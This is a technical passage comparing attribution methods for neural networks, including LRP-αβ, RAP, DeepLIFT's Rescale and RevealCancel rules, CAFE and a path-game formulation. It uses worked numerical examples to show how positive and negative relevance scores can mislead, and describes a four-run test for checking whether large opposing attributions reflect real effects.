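The positive-only rule can also give an input the wrong sign. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which two inputs, both equal to 1, feed two hidden neurons. The first input has weights of 2 and −5, and the second has weights of −1 and 6. Each hidden neuron therefore equals 1, and the output is their sum, 2. The first input's weights sum to −3, but the positive-only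 rule gives both inputs a score of 1. Vukadin and colleagues argue that the second input should score higher than the first, because its positive contribution is 6 and the first's is only 2. Their own rule, absLRP, also keeps only positive contributions but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's total, which gives the inputs 25% and 75% of the relevance.

But if the hidden neurons are ReLUs, setting the first input to zero raises the output from 2 to 6. The first input was lowering the output, yet both rules give it a positive score. Gradient × input gives the first input −3 and the second +5.

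### How far the gross can grow

With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with inputs of both signs splits relevance R into shares of 2R and −R. The net is still R, but the gross triples. After t layers, an initial relevance of 1 can grow to a gross of 3ᵗ, which is about 43 million for 16 layers, while the net remains 1. The gross reaches this limit only if no neuron receives relevance of both signs, because opposite signs partly cancel.

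Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, proved general limits for LRP-αβ. If the relevance at the output is 1, then t layers down

sum of positive scores ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ

sum of negative scores ≥ −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹

For β = 1, an intermediate step in the proof of these limits gives a tighter limit of 3ᵗ. For β = 0, no score is negative and the gross cannot exceed 1. The limits do not depend on the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights in every layer.

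Allowing negative relevance also makes the scores less stable. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues made two sets of 25 noisy copies, averaged the scores within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They first scaled the averages to the same length so that larger scores alone would not increase the distance. On a ResNet-50, the typical distance for squared gradients was 2.2 times that for LRP with β = 0, but about the same as that for LRP with β = 1. With 100 copies in each set, it was 3.1 times the distance for β = 0 and 1.3 times the distance for β = 1.

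The proportional rule divides by the sum of a neuron's contributions, so a sum near zero can inflate both the positive and negative scores. If a neuron has contributions of +6 and −5.99 and a relevance of 2, the rule gives scores of +1,200 and −1,198. Adding a stabiliser of 0.5 to the sum reduces the scores to about +23.5 and −23.5 but loses 98% of the net relevance. This inflation cannot happen in a ReLU network without biases if every layer uses the proportional rule, because a neuron's relevance is then its activation times its gradient and shrinks along with the sum. It can happen when another rule in the layers above, a bias or a different activation function stops relevance from shrinking with the sum.

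LRP-γ has the same weakness when γ is small, and Binder and colleagues' limits for it hold only if γ is large enough to keep the denominator away from zero. The 2026 supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that LRP with too high a β or too low a γ did worse on a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels first. Both settings give negative contributions more weight, but they can also inflate the scores, so the test does not show that inhibition is unimportant.

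### Losing sight of the later layers

An explanation of a class should change when the class changes. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many modified backward rules produce nearly the same heatmap whatever happens in the network's later layers, which decide between the classes.

The proof concerns the positive-only rule, which passes relevance down through each layer using a matrix with no negative entries. The heatmap is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the output. The columns of the matrix nearest the input span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only mixes those columns in non-negative amounts, so the result stays inside the cone. Under mild conditions, the cone narrows with each further layer until it contains a single direction. The heatmap then has the same direction whatever the relevance at the output.

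For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. After five layers, relevance from the first neuron is split 57.2 to 42.8, and relevance from the second is split 57.0 to 43.0. The splits are nearly identical, so the layers above these five can change only the scale of the heatmap and, if the explained logit is negative, the sign of the whole heatmap. Sixt and colleagues saw such reversals when they randomised the last layer.

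They ran three tests on 200 images per network, using a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

- **Another class.** They compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The affected rules scored very close to 1, and the other methods between 0.4 and 0.8.
- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The affected rules kept producing similar heatmaps even after several convolutional layers had lost their training.
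- **Random relevance.** They inserted two random relevance vectors at the same layer, sent both backwards and measured the angle between the results. For the affected rules, the cosine of the angle rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

The affected rules included the positive-only rule, Guided Backpropagation and LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, so keeping some negative relevance does not always prevent the failure. With α = 5 and β = 4, the directions converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. The proportional LRP rule passed, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient × input. DeepLIFT was the only other backward rule to pass. It passed because its positive and negative scores influence each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. Guided Backpropagation needs a separate explanation, because zeroing negative signals makes its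 backward pass non-linear. According to earlier theoretical work, it tends to reconstruct the input image.

Some repairs hide the problem without fixing it. One common repair combines the proportional rule in the final dense layers with LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the resulting heatmaps, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the detail within each region stayed the same. Subtracting the heatmap of the other classes makes the heatmap depend more on the class, but does not stop the directions from merging.

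Binder and colleagues explain LRP's low sensitivity to random weights more favourably. They attribute it to their limits not depending on the size of the weights, which they regard as a form of robustness. That could explain why the size of the scores stays stable, but it doesn't explain Sixt and colleagues' results, because the cosine doesn't depend on size and the test with another class doesn't change the weights.

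*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that randomizing a network's weights often leaves these heatmaps almost unchanged. It argues that the heatmaps show which information in the input the network used, and that users should not read them as scores of the inputs. This interpretation could explain why such heatmaps have helped to find spurious correlations, but it means that a sign no longer shows the direction of an effect. Sarpong and Commey still list failing this kind of randomization check as the typical fault of modified backward rules.

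### Negative scores that mean "little influence"

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) changes what a negative score means. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) noticed that LRP often places large positive and large negative relevance on the same parts of an object, where the two cancel. They argue that a neuron with large contributions of both signs plays a major role and should score high. RAP therefore ranks neurons by the size of their contributions and gives the lowest-ranked ones negative scores.

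The method first computes each neuron's contribution to the predicted logit in the last layer. It then takes absolute values and rescales them to keep the same total. If the logit is positive, every neuron gets a positive score or zero, including those that lowered the logit.

In each layer below, RAP shares out Rⱼ among the positive contributions to neuron j, in proportion to their size. It also creates an extra amount for the negative contributions:

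νⱼ = Rⱼ · Σᵢ|zᵢⱼ⁻| / Σᵢ|zᵢⱼ|

RAP divides νⱼ among the inputs with negative contributions, in proportion to the size of those contributions, and gives each share the same sign as Rⱼ. The layer now has too much relevance, so RAP subtracts the surplus equally from all active neurons, which makes small scores negative.

Suppose three active neurons contribute +6, −4 and 0 to a neuron with relevance 2.

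| Contribution | Share of Rⱼ or νⱼ | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 2 | +1.73 |
| −4 | 0.8 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The input that lowered the neuron's value gets a positive score, and the one that had no effect gets the only negative score. Vukadin and colleagues call the equal subtraction arbitrary and say that Nam and colleagues did not justify it. The subtraction also makes the sign of a neuron's score depend on how many other neurons are active. With only the first two inputs, RAP would subtract 0.4 from each, and neither score would be negative.

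Nam and colleagues tested RAP mainly by checking whether it separates objects from their backgrounds. One measure is a ratio whose numerator is the average positive score outside the object's bounding box plus the average negative score inside it. The denominator is the same sum with inside and outside exchanged, so lower values are better. Another measure is the overlap between the positive area of the heatmap and the object's outline. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

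| Method | Outside–inside ratio (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 62.2% |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.616 | 50.9% |
| Gradient × input | 0.989 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.230 | 45.9% |

RAP's overlap was close to the 64.2% of the best specialised method in their comparison, which had extra supervision for finding objects.

These results show that RAP is good at finding objects, but both measures treat negative scores on the object as errors, although inhibition often occurs there. For example, some strokes of a handwritten 7 could also form a 1. A method that found such strokes would get a worse result than one that just gave the background negative scores. A program that outlined objects without using the network could do well on both measures.

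Nam and colleagues also removed up to 4,000 of the most negative pixels from each image, 100 at a time. Accuracy hardly fell with RAP but fell quickly with the other signed methods. This supports the view that RAP's negative pixels have little influence. The test could not have revealed inhibition, because it used only images that the network had already classified correctly, so accuracy could not rise. A test for inhibition would check whether removing the pixels raises the class's logit.

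RAP does not distinguish between the classes a network predicts, as its first author and two colleagues acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation by Analyzing Comparative Gradients* (Nam, Choi and Lee, 2020), so its signs do not describe effects on a particular class. Their replacement, Relative Sectional Propagation, starts with a map like Grad-CAM's for the target class and subtracts the maps for rival, or "hostile", classes. When the target is a bottle and the image also contains a person, the person should get negative scores.

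However, a ReLU removes the negative values from each map before the subtraction, so a region that lowers the bottle's logit without supporting another class starts at zero, like empty background. The method also rescales the starting map so that its positive scores total twice its negative ones, and it keeps RAP's equal subtraction. A negative score can therefore mean either that a region supports another class or that it matters little, and the overall balance between the signs gives no information about the network.

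In *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, Nam and Lee (2022) concentrate the positive scores further. On photographs from the Pascal VOC data set, Gradient Hedging's highest-scoring pixel fell on the correct object 87.8% of the time, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM. Positive scores covered 12.5% of each image, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. Nam and Lee left RAP and LRP out of this comparison because those methods do not distinguish between classes. Gradient Hedging starts from a signed map for the target class but passes relevance down using the absolute values of the weights, so an inhibitory connection transmits relevance the same way as an excitatory one of equal strength.

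## Rules that carry positive and negative contributions separately

A ReLU's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, so one that receives +3 and −4 outputs 0, just like one that receives nothing. A backward rule that multiplies both contributions by the same factor then gives both inputs a score of zero, although either may have mattered. Some methods avoid this by keeping separate totals of the positive and negative contributions to each neuron. LRP-αβ also splits contributions by sign, but its user fixes the ratio between the two sides in advance, whereas the methods in this section compute it from the network.

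In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) approximate the network around the input with a polynomial. The terms that multiply features together are the interactions. They sort fourteen methods by whether they account for interactions, use several baselines, and separate positive from negative effects. Interactions also have to be divided between inputs at a single ReLU. If +3 alone gives 3, −4 alone gives 0 and the two together give 0, the interaction is −3. Each rule below assigns it differently.

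### DeepLIFT's three rules

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, and records how much each neuron changed. It then gives each change Δx a contribution C to the change in the output, and defines a multiplier

m = C / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope, but measured over the whole change instead of at one point. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do, so a single backward pass scores every input, and the scores are complete. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives three rules for computing the multipliers.

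**The Linear rule** applies to a weighted sum y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and the bias contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs. The rule also sorts the contributions by sign:

Δy⁺ = sum of the positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ

Δy⁻ = sum of the negative terms wᵢΔxᵢ

**The Rescale rule** applies to an activation function y = f(x). It scales both parts by the same factor:

Δy⁺ = (Δy/Δx) · Δx⁺

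Δy⁻ = (Δy/Δx) · Δx⁻

This handles flat regions. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's multiplier is ½ and x receives the full change of 1, as it does with integrated gradients. Rescale also avoids sudden jumps. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input gives x a score of just over 10 as soon as x passes 10, while Rescale gives it only the small increase in the output.

**The RevealCancel rule** replaces Rescale and gives the two parts different multipliers. If x⁰ is the neuron's input at baseline, then

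Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻, where Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the group of positive contributions and the group of negative contributions. The rule therefore needs only four values of f per neuron, instead of one for every subset of inputs.

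DeepLIFT adds each neuron's positive and negative parts together at the next linear layer and sorts the neuron by its net change. For example, a neuron with parts of +3 and −2 and a weight of 1 adds +1 to the positive side. If the parts cancel exactly, DeepLIFT sends half of the weight to each side so that the inputs behind them can still receive scores.

### A network that computes a minimum

The network

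o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

outputs the smaller of two non-negative inputs. With i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, the ReLU receives +3 from i₁ and −2 from i₂. It outputs 1, so o = 3 − 1 = 2. The baseline is zero for both inputs.

Under Rescale, the ReLU's multiplier is 1/1 = 1, so i₁ contributes +3 to the ReLU's output and i₂ contributes −2. The network subtracts that output from i₁, which gives i₁ a total of 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ a total of +2. Integrated gradients also give 0 and 2, because i₂ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline, so the gradient for i₁ is zero.

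RevealCancel computes

Δy⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 2

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

Now i₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ gets 0 − (−1) = 1. These are also the exact Shapley values. Removing either input takes the output from 2 to 0, so a score of 0 for i₁ is misleading if it is read as meaning that i₁ didn't change the output. That score is accurate only for small changes to i₁, which have no effect.

### Veto or noise

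RevealCancel's sensitivity has a cost. For the ReLU that receives +3 and −4, it computes

Δy⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = +1.5

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 3) = −1.5

The output is still at its baseline of 0, but the gross attribution is 3. Rescale assigns zero to both inputs. Ablation is less symmetrical than either rule, because removing the −4 raises the output from 0 to 3, whereas removing the +3 changes nothing.

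The negative input is a real veto if the positive input can occur without it and the rest of the network responds when the neuron fires. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is chest pain and x₂ is pain that gets worse with breathing or movement, a sign that a heart attack is less likely. A patient with both symptoms gets 0, but a patient with only chest pain gets 0.9. Leaving both symptoms out of the explanation would hide the reason for the low estimate.

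Suppose a ReLU receives fifty contributions of +0.1 and fifty of −0.1. RevealCancel gives the positive group +2.5 and the negative group −2.5, although removing any single input changes the output by at most 0.1. The scores depend on the ReLU's output when all the positive contributions are present without any of the negative ones, a case that may never occur in the data. DeepLIFT's developers therefore prefer Rescale when activity below a neuron's threshold is just noise.

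RevealCancel cannot distinguish a veto from noise because it uses only the positive and negative totals. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the neuron, such as how often the positive inputs occur alone and whether removing the negative inputs changes the final output.

### Erasing digits and finding DNA motifs

DeepLIFT's developers tested the rules on a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer. The network classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with the largest positive difference. They measured success by how far this shifted the log-odds from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000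 test images.

RevealCancel did better than the other backward methods, and replacing it with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient × input, and using 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference, which suggests that flat regions and thresholds were not the main problem. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative signals. The test suits DeepLIFT well, since erased pixels are set to zero, which is also their baseline value. It also removes many pixels together, so interactions matter more than they would if pixels were removed one at a time.

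The second experiment used simulated DNA. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns called motifs, and the simulation used the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Each sequence had 200 letters, with A and T each appearing 30% of the time and C and G each 20%. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A sequence could contain up to three copies of a motif. The network had two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one dense layer, and its three outputs detected GATA1, TAL1 and the presence of both. The baseline was the background frequency of each letter.

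For each test sequence, the developers took the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 a high score for the TAL1 output and a low one for the GATA1 output. For the "both" output, it should score both motifs highly, with higher scores when they occur together.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation × input | Gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 output and did not show that the motifs work together |
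| Gradient × input | Scores jumped suddenly at a certain match strength, so some weak matches scored too high |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale | Sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches zero or negative scores for the "both" output |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel on all layers | Missed no strong TAL1 matches, but scores were noisier |
| RevealCancel on the dense layer, Rescale on the convolutional layers | Highlighted both motifs with less noise |

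The missed matches resemble the error in the minimum network, because an output that requires both motifs behaves somewhat like a minimum, and Rescale can give all the credit to one motif. The developers explain the mixed version's success by saying that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors. If a detector does not fire, its input may be just a chance partial match, and Rescale passes no score back to that input. The dense layer combines evidence from detectors that have fired, so opposing contributions there are more likely to matter.

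The simulation determined which motifs defined each label, but the network may have used others. The test therefore shows whether the scores recover the known pattern. It is evidence of how the network makes its predictions only to the extent that the network learned that pattern.

### CAFE: two scores for every feature

Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) returns a positive and a negative score for each feature. It carries two non-negative totals, s⁺ and s⁻, through the network. At the input, a feature above its baseline puts the difference into s⁺ and one below its baseline puts it into s⁻. For a linear layer, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative weights, and split the biases in the same way. Then

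new s⁺ = s⁺W⁺ + s⁻W⁻ + b⁺

new s⁻ = s⁺W⁻ + s⁻W⁺ + b⁻

A negative weight swaps the positive and negative totals. Unlike DeepLIFT, CAFE does not cancel them against each other before passing them on. It also gives biases their own scores, and all the scores, including these, add up to the output minus what the network would produce at the baseline with its biases set to zero.

At an activation function, CAFE combines two quantities. The linear flow describes the change that actually took place. The peak flow adds the changes that the positive or negative total would have caused without the other. A number c between 0 and 1, chosen by the user, sets the mixture:

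(1 − c) · linear flow + c · peak flow

For a ReLU with a baseline of zero, CAFE passes the positive total P and the negative total through unchanged if P is larger. Otherwise, it passes on cP for both. A backward pass then divides the final totals among the features. The table compares this with DeepLIFT at a single ReLU.

| Rule | Inputs +3 and −2, output 1 | Inputs +3 and −4, output 0 |
|---|---|---|
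| Rescale | +3, −2 | 0, 0 |
| RevealCancel | +2, −1 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | +3, −2 | 0, 0 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | +3, −2 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | +3, −2 | +3, −3 |

In the right-hand column, Rescale assigns the whole interaction of −3 to the positive input, CAFE with c = 1 assigns it to the negative input, and RevealCancel splits it equally.

CAFE's separate positive and negative scores can show more than their difference, which Dejl and colleagues call the combined score. In the minimum network with inputs of 3 and 2, i₁ gets a positive score of 3 and a negative score of 3, while i₂ gets a positive score of 2 and a negative score of 0. The combined scores are 0 and 2, the same as Rescale's, but the separate scores show that i₁ had effects that cancelled out. If the inputs are 2 and 3 instead, the ReLU is inactive and the combined scores depend on c. They are 2 and 0 for c = 0, 1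 and 1 for c = 0.5, and 0 and 2 for c = 1.

In an earlier version of *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) used a network that outputs 1 when two yes-or-no inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, which can be written as 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When both inputs are 1, RevealCancel gives each a score of 0, because positive and negative halves from the two ReLUs cancel. CAFE with c = 1 gives each input scores of +1 and −1, and gives the bias 1. The two input scores match the input's effects in the two possible orders. Adding x₁ first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding it after x₂ raises the output from 0 back to 1.

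In another of their examples, a single neuron computes GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂). GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Moving both x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 2 raises the neuron's output by only 0.11.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | +0, −0.05 | +0.16, −0 |
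| CAFE, c = 1 | +49.16, −0.05 | +0.16, −49.16 |

Dejl and colleagues consider integrated gradients' scores far too large, because lowering the neuron's input can raise its output by at most 0.16 from the baseline. CAFE limits the linear flow to prevent such large scores. But the large scores from CAFE with c = 1 do reflect a real effect. Returning x₂ to 1 while leaving x₁ at 2 would raise the output to 49, so the change in x₂ lowers the output by about that much.

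### What CAFE proves, and how it performed

Dejl and colleagues define a conflict by comparing two effects. A set of features C counteracts another set C′ if

[f(x) − f(x without C)] / [f(x without C) − f(x without C and C′)] < 0

The numerator is the effect of C with C′ present, and the denominator is the effect of C′ with C absent. The size of the conflict is the smaller of the two effects, ignoring their signs. For the ReLU with inputs +3 and −4, let C be the −4 and C′ be the +3. The −4 lowers the output from 3 to 0 when the +3 is present, and the +3 alone raises the output from 0 to 3. The ratio is −3/3 = −1, so the −4 counteracts the +3, and the size of the conflict is 3.

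CAFE with c = 1 and a baseline of zero provably never understates a conflict at a single neuron in a fully connected ReLU network. RevealCancel does not meet this standard, because its 1.5 is below the required 3. But the standard requires giving a cancelled feature full credit for what it would have done, which the Shapley value by design does not do.

The guarantee also covers only individual neurons. For example, the function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always 0, but at x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of +1 and the bias −1, because it does not account for the fact that the outer ReLU can never output a positive value.

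*CAFE*'s synthetic tests paired each continuous feature with a yes-or-no feature that could cancel it. Dejl and colleagues knew the weights that generated the data, so they could calculate the expected scores. Across four ReLU networks, the typical error was 2.06–3.18 for integrated gradients, 1.12–1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 0.35–0.52 for CAFE with c = 1. On the two larger GELU networks, c = 0.75 did better than c = 1.

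The roughly twofold gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values suggests that the expected scores gave cancelled features full credit, because a method that gives them zero would then be wrong by the whole effect and one that gives them half would be wrong by half. If so, the test's design favours c = 1. The test also left out RevealCancel, the closest competitor, because the only available software was incompatible with the researchers' tools.

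Tests on real data used infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output after random changes to the input, so lower values are better. The table shows the results for smaller input changes on fully connected networks, using CAFE's combined scores.

| Method | HELOC (credit applications) | MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | Covertype (forest types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.81 | 2.25 | 618.0 |
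| Sampled Shapley values | 12.39 | 2.22 | 577.8 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 14.52 | 2.33 | 616.8 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 11.89 | 2.16 | 605.5 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 12.13 | 2.50 | 617.0 |

Across seven tabular data sets, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed on these networks. On transformers for tabular data, it beat them on five of the seven. Many of the gains were small. Scores that gave cancelled effects full credit predicted the networks' behaviour less well than scores that gave them half credit, whereas full credit did better in most of the synthetic results.

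Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of neurons in the fully connected networks and 30% in the transformers take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which could include neurons whose inputs nearly all pushed in the same direction. The figures may therefore overstate how often negative inputs cancel a strong positive one.

Dejl and colleagues also tested whether conflicts reveal a change in the data. Their conflict score is the smaller of the total positive and total negative scores, which is the amount that cancels. They trained a network on images containing two digits, one above the other, both associated with the label. When they replaced the lower digit with a random one, the conflict score tended to rise. When they replaced it with a picture of clothing, the conflict score did not rise as much, although both replacements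 reduced the network's largest logit by similar amounts. The conflict score could therefore help distinguish familiar features that disagree from unfamiliar ones, but they call this work exploratory.

### Backward paths as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward attribution as a two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a neuron in the layer below. The same player keeps the turn after moving along a positive weight, but the opponent takes over after a negative one.

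In the Stopping Game, the chance of moving to an input is proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If a neuron has incoming weights of 7, 2 and −1, the chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying these chances by 10, the sum of the absolute values, restores the original sizes of the weights. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the players continue through active neurons and stop at inactive ones.

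The game keeps one total for paths with an even number of negative weights and another for paths with an odd number. The paper proves that, for a ReLU network, the gradient is the even total minus the odd total. In the minimum network with inputs of 3 and 2, i₁ has a direct path of weight +1 and a path through the ReLU of weight −1. Its even and odd totals are both 1, so the gradient is 0. For i₂, the single path has two negative weights, so the even total is 1 and the odd total is 0.

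The linear layers follow the same equations as CAFE, but an inactive ReLU sets both totals to zero. The game therefore shows cancellation between active paths, but it doesn't show that the −4 makes the ReLU inactive in the +3 and −4 example.

A second version, the Routing Game, lets the players use the neurons' activations to choose a path. A temperature setting controls how widely they spread their choices. The paper proves that at a temperature of 1 this game reproduces LRP-αβ on ReLU networks. Lower temperatures concentrate the scores on the strongest paths. For transformers, the method keeps the attention pattern fixed and follows only the values that attention passes on, so it does not explain why the model attended where it did.

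The paper first tested whether the paths change when random weights replace the trained ones. It measured this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two networks distribute the paths identically and 1 if they share no paths. The distance rose as soon as one layer had random weights and stayed close to the value for completely random networks. But the heatmaps did not necessarily change as much. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the standard Routing Game's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals when all the weights were random, the highest of any method tested. Sixt and colleagues' criticism of such heatmaps therefore still applies, even though the paths differ.

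The second test used 565 ImageNet images with exact outlines of the objects. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16. Localisation measures how much of the attribution falls on the object, and pixel flipping measures the model's remaining output as the test removes the highest-scoring pixels, up to 20% of the image.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Largest change under input noise (lower is better) |
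|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Routing Game | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

The tuned version used a temperature of 0.4 and gave less weight to parts of the image where noise strongly affected attention. With the same settings, it also localised best on another data set, Pascal VOC, scoring 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competing method. But tuning made the scores less faithful to the model and more sensitive to noise. The standard version already separates the two totals and scored only 0.509, so the improvement in localisation came from the tuning rather than the separation.

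### Choosing a rule for the layer and the purpose

Rescale suits layers of detectors in which activity below the threshold is mostly noise, such as the convolutional layers of the DNA network. RevealCancel suits layers that combine the detectors' results, especially when an output depends on several features being present together. The type of layer is only a rough guide, because Rescale made the MNIST results worse. Users with a test set can compare the two rules layer by layer.

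CAFE with c = 1 is better for finding possible vetoes, provided that the user looks at both scores for each feature. A setting of c = 0.5 has done better at predicting how a model of tabular data responds to changes. Dejl and colleagues applied CAFE mainly to fully connected networks and transformers for tabular data and ran only preliminary tests on convolutional networks, so its performance on images is less certain.

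The Stopping Game helps explain why a gradient is zero. If the positive and negative totals are equal and non-zero, active paths cancelled, but if both totals are zero, no active path connects the feature to the output. When both are zero, RevealCancel or CAFE can show whether an inactive neuron received strong opposing inputs. Running the model with each input removed separately, with both removed and with neither removed can then show whether the opposition affects the output.

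## Testing whether large opposing attributions are real

Suppose feature A has an attribution of +9 and feature B has one of −7, for a net of 2 and a gross of 16. The two features may have separate effects that offset each other, or B may lower the output only when A is present. The scores may also be noise from the gradient or the integration path. Or A and B may be so closely correlated in the data that training gave them large opposite weights with little effect on the predictions.

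Four runs of the model narrow down the possible causes: one with both features, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with neither. An absent feature takes its baseline value, and all other features keep their actual values. The table gives typical outputs for each cause.

| Cause | Both | A alone | B alone | Neither | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 2 | 9 | −7 | 0 | Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree |
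| Veto | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Scores differ between methods |
| Noise | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2 | Scores change with the baseline or with slight changes to the input |
| Correlated inputs | 2 | 9 | −7 | 0 | A and B rarely occur apart in the data |

Separate effects and correlated inputs can produce identical outputs, so only the data can tell them apart.

### The four-run test

The test computes the interaction between the two features:

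interaction = f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

The first two rows show the outputs of the two toy spam filters, where A is three links and B is a known sender. For the linear filter, the interaction is 2 − 9 + 7 + 0 = 0. The opposition is additive, because B lowers the output by 7 whether or not A is present. For the clipped filter, the interaction is 2 − 9 − 0 + 0 = −7, because B lowers the output by 7 only when A is present.

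The clipped filter's Shapley values, 5.5 for A and −3.5 for B, come from the same four outputs. We can't infer the veto from these values alone, because a linear model could also produce them.

The interaction between two features can depend on other features. Deng and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises study rooms with the formula 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The interaction between desk and lamp is 2 when there is a book and 0 when there isn't. Repeating the four runs with all the other features at baseline can reveal this kind of dependence. If the interaction changes, it depends on at least one other feature.

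The result also depends on which output is being explained. If 2, 9, −7 and 0 are log-odds, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.9999, 0.0009 and 0.50. The interaction is zero for the log-odds but 0.38 for the probabilities. The test should therefore use the output that the scores explain.

Removing a single pixel from an image rarely changes the model's output much, so A and B should be groups of pixels, such as all the strongly positive ones and all the strongly negative ones.

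### Large scores without an effect

If the output barely changes in any of the four runs, the large scores are an artefact of the method. Integrated gradients can produce this even without numerical error. Take

f = 21 · A · B · (A − B)

with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 0 in all four runs, so the Shapley values are also 0. But integrated gradients gives A a score of +7 and B a score of −7.

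A and B are equal everywhere on the straight line from the baseline, so the output stays at 0. Where both equal α, the gradient is 21α² for A and −21α² for B. The two cancel in the output, but each accumulates in its own feature's score.

The scores reflect something about the function, since the output is 5.25 when A is 1 and B is 0.5. But they do not show that A raised this output by 7.

A third feature can also hide a real effect. If the output is the larger of A and C, removing A doesn't change the output when C is just as large. Repeating the runs with the other features at baseline would reveal A's effect.

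### Noise along the integration path

Image classifiers have the same problem on a larger scale. With thousands of pixels, the terms under the integral can be large at a point where they nearly cancel and the output barely changes, and each term still counts towards its own pixel's score.

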